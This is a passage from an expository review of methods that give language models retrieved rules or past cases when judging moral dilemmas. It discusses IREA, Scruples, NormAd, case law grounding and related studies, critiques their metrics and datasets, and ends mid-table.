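Han and colleagues' method, IREA (Intermediate Representation-based Embedding Alignment), rewrites the story and the rule in the same form before comparing them. The form separates the situation, which is the context in which someone acts, from the behaviour, which is the action being judged. Han and colleagues take the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who argued in *Frame Analysis* (1974) that an action gets its meaning from its context. For instance, refusing a request can be reasonable in one setting and rude in another.

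GPT-4o-mini first reads each rule and writes down the situation in which the rule applies and the behaviour it requires, which is done once, in advance. For each story, the same model extracts the situation that creates the dilemma and the behaviour "that could be considered problematic", and is instructed to replace particular names and objects with general categories. The model is given three worked examples for both tasks. The system then embeds the rewritten texts and ranks the rules by cosine similarity, as before.

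Only the search uses the rewritten texts. The judging model receives the original story and the retrieved rules in their original wording. A poor rewrite can therefore cause the search to return the wrong rule, but the judging model still has the facts of the story.

Han and colleagues illustrate the method with a story about a disrespectful friend.

| Text | Situation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
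| Story | a friend repeatedly treats you disrespectfully | not reaching out and avoiding the friend |
| Rule | a friend consistently treats you disrespectfully | distancing yourself from that friend |

The rewritten texts are nearly paraphrases of each other, so any reasonable embedding model will place them close together. But the word "disrespectfully" now contains much of the moral judgment. The person avoiding the friend tells the story, and the friend might describe the same events as a busy few months. If GPT-4o-mini's rewrite keeps the narrator's description, the search will tend to return rules for people with disrespectful friends. Part of the moral interpretation therefore happens before the search, as it does with the nine components in ProEthica.

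The two-part form also has no place for a conflict between norms. For the apartment building, a rewrite might give "you learn in confidence of a danger to other people" and "keeping silent about it". That could retrieve a rule about keeping promises and a rule about warning people, without showing which matters more. Han and colleagues accept that two components may not capture conflicts or priorities among norms. The form also has no separate place for intentions and consequences, though *Moral Stories* treats each as a separate part of a story. When they matter, the model has to include them in the situation.

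Han and colleagues compared IREA with plain embedding search and with three earlier methods that rewrite only the query. HyDE has a model invent a rule that would settle the story, then searches for real rules that resemble it. Query2doc also has a model invent a rule, but searches with both that rule and the original story. Rewrite-Retrieve-Read has a model rephrase the story to suit the search. HyDE has a weakness on moral questions, because the model has to choose a verdict before it can invent a rule. If the verdict is wrong, the search may return real rules that support it.

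### How often does the search find the rule?

The tests use two datasets. One is *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), which contains 32,766 anecdotes from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one anecdote, the poster shut the door on an insurance salesman before he could speak, and all seven voters blamed the salesman. Commenters can also blame the poster, everyone or no one, or ask for more information, and the most popular answer becomes the label. The median story has eight votes. Because many stories divided the voters, Lourie and colleagues recommended predicting how the votes would split. Han and colleagues instead ask for a single word, "Right" or "Wrong", on 1,466 stories, and they do not explain how they reduced five answers to two.

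The second dataset, NormAd, covers etiquette in 75 countries. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built it by taking customs from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and having GPT-4-turbo write short stories in which someone follows a custom, breaks it, or does something to which it doesn't apply. In one story set in Egypt, a dinner guest empties his plate to show his appreciation, although the custom is to leave a little food. Han and colleagues use 1,818 of the stories.

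Each story has one gold rule, the rule the test counts as correct. The table gives Recall@1 and Recall@10 as percentages for retrieval with an embedding model called E5.

| Method | Scruples, first | Scruples, top ten | NormAd, first | NormAd, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 21.1 | 49.1 | 21.0 | 71.0 |
| HyDE | 29.7 | 54.1 | 22.3 | 79.6 |
| Query2doc | 24.6 | 53.1 | 24.8 | 73.5 |
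| Rewrite-Retrieve-Read | 24.1 | 53.5 | 24.2 | 79.6 |
| IREA | 35.5 | 65.5 | 30.3 | 91.1 |

IREA is clearly the best of the five. The three worked examples it receives do not explain its lead over HyDE, which receives none, because IREA without examples still finds 64.8% of the gold rules for Scruples in the top ten. It is also practical to run, since the rewriting takes about two seconds per story.

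IREA's lead depends on the embedding model and the wording of the rules. When Han and colleagues replaced E5 with a larger embedding model, LLM2Vec, plain search ranked the gold rule first for 32.8% of the NormAd stories, compared with 31.0% for IREA. On Scruples, the same change increased IREA's lead. With rules written by four different Qwen models, IREA's lead over the next best method at ten results ranged from 1.4 to 14.8 percentage points.

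Han and colleagues attribute the success to rewriting both texts. Their ablation, which removes one rewrite at a time, supports this more strongly for NormAd than for Scruples.

| Rewritten text | Scruples, first | Scruples, top ten | NormAd, first | NormAd, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.1 | 49.1 | 21.0 | 71.0 |
| Rule only | 19.5 | 47.5 | 24.6 | 78.6 |
| Story only | 31.1 | 65.3 | 27.8 | 86.0 |
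| Both | 35.5 | 65.5 | 30.3 | 91.1 |

On Scruples, rewriting only the story improves the top ten results almost as much as rewriting both the story and the rules. Rewriting the rules helps move the gold rule to first place, but it makes retrieval slightly worse if the story is not rewritten too. Someone with a large corpus and a small budget could reasonably rewrite only the stories and show the judging model several rules.

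Two failures show how the rewriting goes wrong. In one story, a man ends a long relationship because his girlfriend never trusted him, after a final argument over a photograph on her phone. The rewrite kept the photograph, and the search returned a rule about taking intimate pictures of an ex. In the case of the secret holiday, the model rewrote the rule about consulting a partner and added examples, including moving to a new city and changing jobs. These made the rule less similar to a story about annual leave.

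In the holiday case, the search returned a rule that you may set boundaries on your labour and time even if others disagree. The test counts this as an error, but the rule supports the narrator's refusal. So, on a natural reading, does the gold rule, under which the partner was wrong not to ask. Forbes and colleagues found four rules for a single punch, so a test that accepts only one rule per story will mark some useful answers as mistakes. The model can also get the verdict wrong when the search finds the gold rule. Verdict accuracy is therefore the more important measure.

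### Does the rule change the verdict?

Han and colleagues had three models judge the stories: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b. All three are fairly small and were released in 2024. They had to answer in one word, so they could not explain why a rule did or did not apply. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Dataset and model | No rule | One rule, plain search | One rule, IREA | Five rules, IREA | Gold rule |
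|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples, GPT-4o-mini | 70.74 | 68.55 | 71.76 | 77.97 | 86.15 |
| Scruples, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.78 | 63.78 | 67.87 | 71.01 | 78.99 |
| Scruples, Gemma-2-9b | 63.03 | 65.69 | 69.71 | 72.71 | 81.31 |
| NormAd, GPT-4o-mini | 80.14 | 91.03 | 95.32 | 95.38 | 97.85 |
| NormAd, Qwen2.5-7B | 78.82 | 90.26 | 92.85 | 91.36 | 95.32 |
| NormAd, Gemma-2-9b | 81.31 | 90.54 | 94.55 | 93.62 | 95.43 |

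Rules help in nearly every row, and better matching helps further. On Scruples, GPT-4o-mini gains about 7 percentage points from five IREA rules. It scores 74.69% with five rules from plain search, so slightly more than half of the gain comes from having rules and the rest from the better search.

The first row contains a warning, though. One rule from plain search makes GPT-4o-mini worse than no rule, and one rule from IREA adds only a single point, even though the gold rule adds fifteen. A rough calculation suggests why. IREA ranks the gold rule first for 35.47% of the Scruples stories. Suppose that on those stories GPT-4o-mini is as accurate as it is with the gold rule in general, and call its accuracy on the remaining stories $x$. Then

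$$71.76 = 0.3547\times 86.15 + 0.6453\,x$$

which gives $x\approx 63.9$. On this estimate a single rule other than the gold one costs GPT-4o-mini about 7 points compared with no rule. The same calculation for other rows gives a mixed picture.

| Dataset and model | No rule | Another rule (estimate) | Gold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples, GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 63.9 | 86.2 |
| Scruples, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.8 | 61.8 | 79.0 |
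| NormAd, GPT-4o-mini | 80.1 | 94.2 | 97.9 |
| NormAd, Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 91.8 | 95.3 |

The estimates are approximate, since stories whose rules are easy to find may also be easy to judge. But the difference between the datasets is large, and how NormAd was built probably explains it. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write several stories from the same country's customs on the same topic. If the search misses the gold rule for a story about dinner in Egypt, it may well return the rule from another story about dinner in Egypt, which will work just as well. A forum story about a particular marriage is less likely to closely resemble another story in its dataset.

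The most likely reason that a wrong rule hurts GPT-4o-mini and helps Qwen2.5-7B is that GPT-4o-mini is more accurate to begin with. It judges 71% of the stories correctly by itself, and a rule about something else can change a correct verdict to a wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B starts at 58%, so even a loosely relevant rule may add a consideration missing from its own answer. For comparison, about 63% of individual votes in a sample from Scruples clear the author of blame. Han and colleagues do not report how many of their own stories have "Right" as the answer, so it is hard to tell how much better either model does than simple guessing.

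Separate evidence suggests that giving models a rule influences their answers. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, asked GPT-3.5 the same moral questions in several different wordings. With a human-written rule in the prompt, its consistency score rose from 0.438 to 0.548. The score measures only whether the answers agree with one another, so a model that faithfully follows a bad rule will also score higher.

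In one failure in IREA, a man reads his girlfriend's messages to her ex while she is in the shower. The search returned a rule about leaving someone who repeatedly violates your privacy, and the model judged the man "Right". The rule is on the correct topic and implies that he was wrong, but it is addressed to the victim of the snooping. A model that takes "you" to mean the narrator would wrongly side with him. In another story, the narrator tells a partner that it is too soon to marry. The search found the gold rule, which advises taking time before a major commitment, but the model still judged the narrator "Wrong".

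### A corpus from somewhere else

In the tests so far, the corpus contains a rule written for every story, which no real corpus does. A hospital or a school would have a fixed set of norms, and people would bring it problems that the norms weren't written for. Han and colleagues therefore also tested 2,000 rules from a different dataset, from Sabri and Bsher's *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning* (2023). They used the same 1,466 stories from Scruples, but none now had a gold rule. The table shows accuracy with rules that IREA retrieved.

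| Model | No rule | One | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.74 | 66.37 | 70.60 | 71.42 | 72.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.78 | 62.89 | 64.26 | 65.42 | 65.89 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 63.03 | 66.71 | 66.85 | 67.53 | 66.51 |

With one rule, GPT-4o-mini gets about 64 more stories wrong than with none. With ten, it gets about 19 more right, a gain of 1.3 points. Its gain from five rules shrinks from 7.2 points to 0.7, while the two weaker models keep roughly half of theirs. Qwen2.5-7B still improves by 8 points with ten rules but remains well below GPT-4o-mini with no rules. An operator who could afford GPT-4o-mini would gain more by switching to it than by adding the corpus.

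The one-rule scores are also quite close to the earlier estimates for when the rule is not the gold one. No rule here is the gold one, and GPT-4o-mini scores 66.37% against an estimate of 63.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B scores 62.89% against an estimate of 61.8%.

Han and colleagues conclude that IREA's rules provide useful guidance even without a gold rule for each story. This is a fair conclusion for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b, but for GPT-4o-mini it holds only in that IREA usually lowers the score less than other methods do. Ten rules from plain search leave GPT-4o-mini at 70.60%, just below its score with no rules, and with a single rule HyDE does slightly better than IREA.

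Adding rules seems to protect GPT-4o-mini from a poorly matched one. It does four points better with three rules than with one, although none of them was written for the story. Perhaps the model treats a single rule as the standard it must apply, but picks the one that fits when it is given several. Han and colleagues do not test this, but a simple test would be to tell the model that some of the rules may be irrelevant.

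Sabri and Bsher took the stories in this corpus from r/AmItheAsshole, the forum that also supplied Scruples, so the rules come from the community whose votes decide the correct answers. Han and colleagues do not report checking whether any posts appear in both datasets. Rules from another community or a professional code would probably match the forum's verdicts less often.

### Where the gold rules came from

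GPT-4o-mini's 86.15% with the gold rule probably overstates how much a perfect search would help. Scruples doesn't include rules, so Han and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write one for each test story. They say they followed the procedure of Bonagiri and colleagues, who gave the model a question together with its answer and asked for the rule of thumb behind them.

Bonagiri and colleagues had to include the model's answer in that procedure because they wanted to find out which rule the model had followed. Using the procedure to write gold rules is riskier. If Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the forum's verdict as the "answer", the rule it wrote could contain that verdict, and the judging model would only have to repeat it. Han and colleagues print many of their prompts but not this one, so it is unclear whether the verdict leaked.

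The published examples are not reassuring. The gold rule for the man whose girlfriend never trusted him begins by advising "you" to end such a relationship, and it includes the phrase "despite your faithful behavior and honesty". At 31 words, it is three times as long as the average rule in *Social Chemistry 101*, and it is closer to a verdict on his case than to a general rule. Even if Claude Haiku 4.5 was never given the votes, it had to judge each story to write this way, so the judging model receives a newer model's judgment along with the rule. Han and colleagues could separate the effect of the rule from the effect of that judgment by reporting how often Claude Haiku 4.5 agrees with the forum when it judges the stories directly.

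NormAd has a different version of the same problem. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo a custom and the desired answer, and it wrote the story and the rule together. They acknowledge that a model given the rule has an entailment problem to solve, meaning that it only has to check whether the story complies. If the rule is that guests should leave food on the plate, and the story is that Michael emptied his, answering takes no moral judgment. High scores in this setting show that a model can apply a clear rule to a clear case.

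Han and colleagues also removed NormAd's neutral stories, in which the rule is irrelevant to what the character does, reasoning that a model could get these right only if the search supplied an irrelevant rule. That makes sense for an experiment on retrieval, but it makes the judging easier. When Rao and colleagues supplied the rule and allowed all three answers, people were right 95.6% of the time and the best models less than 82%. With two answers, Han and colleagues' models reach 95% to 98%. Some of that improvement may come from newer models. But a system in use will often retrieve irrelevant rules, and the two-answer test doesn't measure whether it can recognize them.

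Gemma-2-9b has the same accuracy (81.31%) and F1 score (80.97, a related measure that balances two kinds of error) with the gold rule on Scruples as it has without a rule on NormAd, so one pair of figures is probably a mistake. The NormAd pair is more likely to be wrong, because no whole number of correct answers on its 1,818 stories gives 81.31% (1,478 gives 81.30% and 1,479 gives 81.35%). On the 1,466 Scruples stories, 1,192 correct answers give 81.31%. The other five NormAd accuracies with no rule or the gold rule all correspond to whole numbers of answers. An error in the NormAd figure would change Gemma-2-9b's reported gain of 13.24 points from one rule on that dataset, but not the main conclusions, because the other two models improve by similar amounts.

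### Writing a rule instead of finding one

HyDE writes a rule for the story before searching the corpus. One could give that rule directly to the judging model without searching, but Han and colleagues do not report trying this. Two other studies tried something closer to this, and their results differ.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, two models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, on *Social Chemistry 101* and the Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC), a collection of moral exchanges between people and chatbots. They trained one version to give a judgment directly and another to write a rule of thumb before the judgment. The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how closely the generated judgment resembles the reference text.

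| Model and dataset | Judgment only | Rule, then judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MIC | 0.671 | 0.660 |
| Llama3-8B, MIC | 0.684 | 0.660 |
| Mistral-7B, *Social Chemistry 101* | 0.724 | 0.763 |
| Llama3-8B, *Social Chemistry 101* | 0.759 | 0.755 |

Writing a rule first lowered the score in three of the four comparisons, though one of the drops was tiny. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judgments are so short that learning to write a much longer rule makes training harder. The lower scores are limited evidence against rules because they measure resemblance to a reference text, and a judgment with the opposite meaning can share most of its words with the correct one. The models also had to rely on rules they had written themselves, so an error in the rule could carry over into the judgment. The study is therefore a reason to doubt that training on rules will teach a model to judge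 well, but it provides little evidence about the effect of giving a good rule to a model that can already follow instructions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, had more success by giving the two jobs to different models. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to write the cultural norms that apply to a situation, then gave these norms to an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B. They also tried giving the second model norms retrieved from the first one's training data. On SafeWorld, a set of questions with cultural expectations behind them, the second model's answers reflected at least one expected norm 52.4% of the time without supplied norms, 49.1% to 50.9% with retrieved norms, and 76.8% with generated ones. On another dataset, CultureBank, retrieval cut the figure from 81.3% to about half, while generated norms left it almost unchanged at 81.6%.

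This agrees with the GPT-4o-mini result, where badly fitting rules were worse than none. But the comparison between writing norms and retrieving them isn't fair. Zhang and colleagues retrieved norms from a store of about 2,000 statements not designed to cover the test questions, and they searched it by ordinary methods without rewriting anything. Their scores also measure whether an answer mentions the right norms, not whether it reaches the right verdict. And much of the gain on SafeWorld came from using a larger model, since Qwen3.5-9B reached 72.7% before any special training.

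Generated rules come only from the model, so users have no source to look up or challenge, and none of these scores measure that drawback. This may not matter much for table manners, but an engineer who reported a client to the authorities would need to be able to cite the ethical code.

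## Do past decisions guide a model better than written rules?

An engineer can cite a written code or a record of past decisions, which many organisations have built up without planning to. For example, the moderators of an online forum may publish ten rules and then remove thousands of comments. Those removals show how the moderators interpret the rules and sometimes reveal standards they never wrote down.

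Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether a record of past decisions guides new decisions better than general rules do. They use legal terms, calling a list of rules a "constitution" and the record of past decisions "case law". They tried their method with both people and language models.

### From old decisions to a new one

In this method, software embeds the new case and retrieves the 15 past cases closest to it by cosine similarity. A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable. A past case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, and not applicable if it differs in some critical respect, as the Board of Ethical Review found when it distinguished Case 82-2.

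Finally, a program adopts the most common decision among the accepted precedents. If decisions tie, the program uses the closest precedent among those tied. If the person or model accepts no precedents, the program copies the decision in the closest of the 15 cases. Chen and Zhang call the precedents binding because whoever selects them has no further influence on the verdict.

Suppose someone on a video game forum writes that the latest patch ruined the game and invites everyone to complain on the writer's Discord server (a private chat room). The forum's rules forbid advertising but do not mention chat servers. The search returns 15 old comments, all invented for this example.

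| Retrieved comments | Number | Past decision | Accepted as precedents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the patch, with no link | 6 | Keep | No |
| Insults aimed at the developers | 3 | Remove | No |
| Invitations to the writer's own chat server | 4 | Remove | Yes |
| Links to the developers' official chat server | 2 | Keep | Yes |

Four of the six accepted precedents support removal, so the program removes the comment. If it had counted all 15 retrieved comments, it would have kept the new one by eight to seven, because many of them share only a topic with it.

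The verdict also depends on how strict the selection is. The language model in the study, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, compared the new comment with one old comment at a time and also saw the decision on the old one. Under its instructions, an old decision was relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment". This is much looser than Chen and Zhang's definition of a precedent. A model that applied it literally would also accept the six complaints about the patch, and the vote would become eight to four for keeping the comment.

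### Rules against cases

Chen and Zhang compared the two approaches on two kinds of decision. One was whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole. An answer was correct if it matched what the moderators had done. For r/AmItheAsshole, the question was therefore whether a comment could stay up, not who was wrong in the quarrel it discussed.

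The other was how toxic a social media post is, on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters were in two groups. Both had seen toxic posts online, but only one had been a target of them. The correct answer for each group was its average rating, rounded to a whole number.

Thirty-five Reddit users and 60 crowd workers took part, each matched to one of the five groups. Some judged with cases and others with rules, and the language model judged under both conditions. The moderation rules were the community's published guidelines, and the toxicity rules came from the original raters' instructions. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with cases than with rules.

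| Group | People: gain | p-value | Model: gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, never targeted | 16.7 | 0.010 | 23.6 | 0.004 |
| Toxicity, targeted | 19.1 | 0.019 | 20.8 | 0.006 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 0.045 | 23.9 | 0.011 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 0.029 | 32.9 | 0.006 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 0.721 | 10.6 | 0.229 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two approaches were equally accurate. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, cases did significantly better in four of the five groups, both for people and for the model.

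These large gains were measured on small samples. Each participant judged a batch of ten items, and r/Coronavirus had only one batch, so the human result for that subreddit depends on ten comments. If three people judged those comments under each condition, as Chen and Zhang planned, the gain of 23.3 points amounts to seven more correct answers out of 30.

Running several tests also makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. A common, rather strict correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 for five groups. Three of the model's gains pass this threshold, and its gain on r/Coronavirus narrowly misses. Of the gains for people, the first is borderline and the rest fail. The evidence that cases work better than rules is therefore stronger for the model than for people.

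An older result also suggests that written rules alone don't give a model enough information. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities and asked it to flag comments that broke them. Its median accuracy was 64%, and its median precision, the share of flagged comments that broke the rules, was 83%. Low accuracy with high precision suggests that the model mainly missed violations. This would be expected if moderators also enforce unwritten norms, though GPT-3.5 was weak by current standards and may simply have misread some of the rules.

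### Do the precedents have to bind?

After marking the 15 cases, each participant gave a personal verdict on the new case and was free to disagree with the precedents. This let Chen and Zhang check whether showing people similar cases as examples is enough.

In the four groups where binding precedents had beaten the rules, the free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules (p-values from 0.266 to 0.635). These were the same people looking at the same cases on the same screen. Apparently they could recognise which old decisions were relevant, but did not follow them closely enough in their own verdicts to gain much from them.

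That reading needs some caution because, with samples this small, a moderate benefit from examples could easily fail to reach significance. Chen and Zhang also do not report a direct test of the binding verdicts against the free ones, which would be the natural way to measure what binding adds.

On r/AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed. Free verdicts were 20.0 points more accurate than verdicts based on rules (p = 0.020), while binding precedents improved accuracy by only 3.3 points. Forcing people to follow the precedents they had selected therefore lowered their accuracy by almost 17 points. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators tolerate a lot of ambiguous content, which would leave less for precedents to clarify. This might explain why binding precedents helped so little, but not why the same precedents were so useful to people who were free to depart from them.

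Chen and Zhang did not test the language model in a free condition because they could not fit all the precedents into one prompt. Current models accept much longer inputs, so the test would now be easy to run, and it matters for nearly every other system described so far. IREA, for example, puts its retrieved rules into the prompt but does not constrain how the judging model uses them, which is closer to showing people examples than to binding them. The model's gains of 20 to 33 points come from a system in which the model never gave a verdict itself, so pasting old cases into a prompt may not work as well.

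### How many cases, and what does choosing them add?

Chen and Zhang also estimated how accurate the decisions would have been with 1, 3, 5 or 10 retrieved cases by discarding every selected precedent outside the smaller set. For the model, this is the same as rerunning the test, since it judged each old case separately. But people saw all 15 cases on one screen, and might have judged the first three differently if they had seen only those three.

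Accuracy had no consistent relationship with the number of cases and did not differ significantly between one size and the next. In several groups accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. It seemed to level off at three cases for toxicity raters who had never been targeted and at five for r/Coronavirus, while accuracy for r/Games was still rising at ten. Results with one or three cases were erratic. The paper's abstract describes larger sets as beneficial, which is a little stronger than these findings support. It is safer to conclude that a very short list is risky and that nobody can tell in advance how long the list should be.

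The study includes two reference lines for judging the selection step. The first, the "oracle", counts a case as correct if any of the retrieved cases has the right decision. This is a loose upper limit on what selection could achieve, because when there are only two possible decisions, any list with both a "keep" and a "remove" counts as correct.

The second line is more useful. It shows the result of accepting every retrieved case and counting the decisions, an old machine-learning method called k-nearest neighbours. In the chat server example, this method gives the eight-to-seven vote for keeping the comment. The gap between this line and the full method shows how much selection adds. If the two were close, the benefit would come almost entirely from having labelled cases and a good embedding model, and the language model's 15 separate judgments would add little to a simple count. Chen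 and Zhang plot the line but report no statistical test against it. Their main comparison is with rules, so the significant results don't establish that the model reasoned well about precedents.

### Is it a fair contest?

The past cases had an advantage over the rules that had little to do with the case format. They included decisions by the same moderators, or the same group of raters, whose decisions people and the model then had to predict. Chen and Zhang used a random tenth of each dataset as precedents and another tenth as test items. The rules didn't include any information on how anyone had applied them.

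The toxicity task shows the problem most clearly. Suppose a group's average ratings nearly all fall between 2 and 3, because averaging pulls ratings towards the middle of the scale. A model given a list of signs of toxicity might reasonably rate an ugly insult 5, but if the method retrieves a few similar insults rated 3, the model will answer 3. The precedents may have corrected only the model's use of the scale, without teaching it anything about what this group finds offensive. Both groups of raters also had the same list of rules, so the rules could not reflect any difference between people who had been targets of abuse and people who had not.

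Researchers could separate these effects by testing more conditions. They could write new rules after reading the same past decisions, or add a few randomly chosen decisions to the existing rules. If either change closed most of the gap, then information about the community's standards was what helped, and its form would matter less. Testing cases from a different community would also be useful, because it would keep the form but remove the information about this community's standards.

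The result is still useful to a forum. A moderation team with a large record of decisions wants to predict what it would decide, and it should use inside information to do so. But a hospital opening its first ethics service has no such record, and it may not want to repeat its past decisions if some were wrong. A model that treats precedents as binding will repeat a consistent mistake, and the test will count each repetition as correct.

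### Fifty thousand quarrels

In *Context is Key*, Boraske and Burns (2025) retrieved past cases to judge people's conduct, a task quite different from moderating comments. The cases were r/AmItheAsshole posts about real quarrels, along with the forum's verdicts. For an earlier master's thesis, *The Efficacy of Finetuning Large Language Models for Interpersonal Conflict Resolution*, Boraske (2024) trained two older models, Flan-T5 and Llama-2-Chat, on data from the same forum rather than retrieving cases.

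The system stores about 50,000 posts as embeddings. When a new post arrives, it retrieves the most relevant old ones and passes them to GPT-4o one at a time, so that the model forms a judgment and gradually refines it. Here, too, precedents serve as examples, and GPT-4o can disagree with their verdicts. The order of the cases could matter, because the model may be slow to revise a judgment it has already formed, or may give the last case too much weight.

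Boraske and Burns report that the system reached an accuracy of 83% and a Matthews correlation of 0.469, outperforming GPT-4o prompted directly. The share of toxic responses also fell from 22.53% to almost none, though this does not show whether the verdicts were right.

### Why 83% can be less than it seems

The same answers have an accuracy of 83%, which seems high, but only a moderate correlation of 0.469, because the forum usually sides with the person who posts. DVC, a software project that released its own collection of these posts, found that most ended in a verdict of "Not the Asshole" or "No Assholes Here". A program that cleared every poster would therefore be right most of the time.

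The Matthews correlation coefficient corrects for this. It uses the four possible results of a yes-or-no judgment. Here a true positive (TP) is a poster whom both the forum and the system blame, and a true negative (TN) is one whom both clear. A false positive (FP) is a poster whom only the system blames, and a false negative (FN) one whom only the forum blames. The formula is

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\times TN-FP\times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

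The result is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for guessing and -1 for complete disagreement. Suppose the forum blames 200 of 1,000 posters and clears 800, and a system gives the following answers.

| | Forum blames | Forum clears |
|---|---|---|
| System blames | 115 | 85 |
| System clears | 85 | 715 |

The system is right 830 times out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 83%. Its correlation is

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{115\times 715-85\times 85}{\sqrt{200\times 200\times 800\times 800}}=\frac{75{,}000}{160{,}000}\approx 0.469$$

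These invented counts match both published figures. In this example, the system blames only 115 of the 200 posters the forum blamed (57.5%), and it also blames 85 whom the forum cleared. A program that cleared everyone would be 80% accurate, just three points lower. Its correlation would be 0 by convention, because the formula would divide by zero.

The real split between verdicts may have been different, but it can't have been even. If the system had to choose between two verdicts and half the posters were in the wrong, an accuracy of 83% would give a correlation of at least 0.66. For the correlation to be only 0.469, the more common verdict must make up at least three-quarters of the posts. It could make up 85%, in which case clearing everyone would be more accurate than the system. The correlation is clearly above zero, so GPT-4o with old cases does distinguish between posters whom the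 forum blames and posters whom it clears, but much less reliably than 83% suggests.

For the same reason, accuracies from different collections of posts are hard to compare. DVC trained a simple classifier that only counted words and reached 62.0% accuracy, modestly above chance on that data. The 21-point difference from Boraske and Burns's system means little unless both collections have a similar share of blamed posters. Their comparison with direct prompting is more informative, because it tests the same model with and without the old cases. The change in the correlation would be the most useful figure in that comparison, since accuracy could rise simply because the retrieved verdicts led GPT-4o to clear people more often.

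The word-counting classifier's five most informative words included "mom", "wife" and "dad". If the forum tends to blame or clear people according to the kind of relationship involved, old posts about the same relationship will help predict the verdict on a new one, even if the two quarrels raise different moral questions. Retrieval could therefore improve a system's score without finding a single good analogy. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue more broadly that checking whether a model matches human verdicts may not measure the moral reasoning it would need as an adviser.

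### The argument for analogy

The experiments so far use past decisions for prediction. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) makes a broader case for using them. Alignment is the effort to make AI models act according to human values, and jurisprudence is the study of how judges should decide cases. Caputo thinks both fields face the problem of how to use language written today to control what someone powerful will decide in situations nobody has foreseen.

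Caputo's argument starts from a simplified picture of a judge. She begins with the rules in statutes or a constitution, then turns to precedents to see what those rules mean in practice. Each precedent applies a rule to particular facts, and a varied series of them removes ambiguities in the rule. The precedents also limit her, since she can't depart far from them. If the past cases allow more than one answer, she has to choose by appealing to values such as justice. Her decision then becomes a precedent for others. Caputo sees a similar structure in a language model, which extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt and needs some further guide when several continuations are plausible.

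He concludes that developers should combine rules with cases. Much of his discussion concerns training, including Constitutional AI, a method developed at the AI company Anthropic that uses written principles to shape a model's behaviour, but the reason for wanting cases also applies to retrieval. He wrote the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the University of Washington researchers behind case law grounding, so he is not an independent judge of their method.

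One of his two main guides is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that lawyers reason largely by analogy. A central idea in Sunstein's work is the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept the same result without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, a Kantian and a utilitarian may both conclude that the engineer should warn the tenants. Toulmin saw this kind of agreement on the commission on research with human subjects. The idea is attractive for AI because a model's users will never agree on a single moral theory but may agree on many cases.

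Analogy in law faces the same objection as radical casuistry, that we need a principle to tell which resemblances matter. Ronald Dworkin, the other legal theorist Caputo draws on, makes this objection forceful with examples such as the English case of *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. A woman was at home when a car crash injured her family. She learned of it from a neighbour, saw her family at the hospital and suffered severe shock. Earlier courts had compensated people who suffered shock at the scene of an accident or very soon afterwards, and the case raises the question of whether those precedents support her claim.

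The earlier decisions all fit at least two rules. One compensates only people who were at or near the scene, and the other compensates anyone whose shock the careless driver could have foreseen. The two rules give opposite answers in her case, so further study of the old cases will not settle it. Dworkin holds that a judge must ask a moral question, namely which principle shows the law in its best light.

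Sunstein accepts that analogies involve principles, but he thinks these can be modest ones that people work out while comparing cases, without having to derive them from a general theory. A judge might decide that an hour's delay should make no difference to a mother's claim, and leave open how far liability extends. Ethics boards seem to work this way too. The NSPE Board did not need a theory of professional duty to see that nobody was at risk in Case 82-2.

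The exchange exposes a weakness in case law grounding, which leaves out even the modest principle. To save effort, Chen and Zhang ask only whether each old case applies, not why, so their method can fail where the Board's reasoning mattered most. In Case 89-7 the Board had one precedent on each side, and if a model judged that both applied, the vote would be tied. The program would then follow the case with the closer wording. That would almost certainly be the house inspection, so the program would tell the engineer to keep quiet about the danger. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that their version is simple, that real courts would deliberate further over conflicting precedents, and that fuller analogical reasoning might improve it.

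### Building cases on purpose

Another way to answer the objection is to improve the collection. An archive contains only the disputes that people happened to bring, and two neighbouring cases usually differ in many ways at once. *Case Repositories*, a 2023 workshop paper by Kevin Feng and colleagues that Caputo cites, proposes constructing cases deliberately. The process starts with "seed" cases, which are questions someone might ask an AI system in a particular field. Experts in that field then identify the important ways such cases can differ. A language model writes new versions by varying these, and members of the public judge the results and help improve them.

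For the apartment building, engineers might name how serious the defect is and whether the owner has agreed to repair it. The model could then write four versions. The verdicts below are invented.

| Defect | Owner agrees to repair it | Owner refuses |
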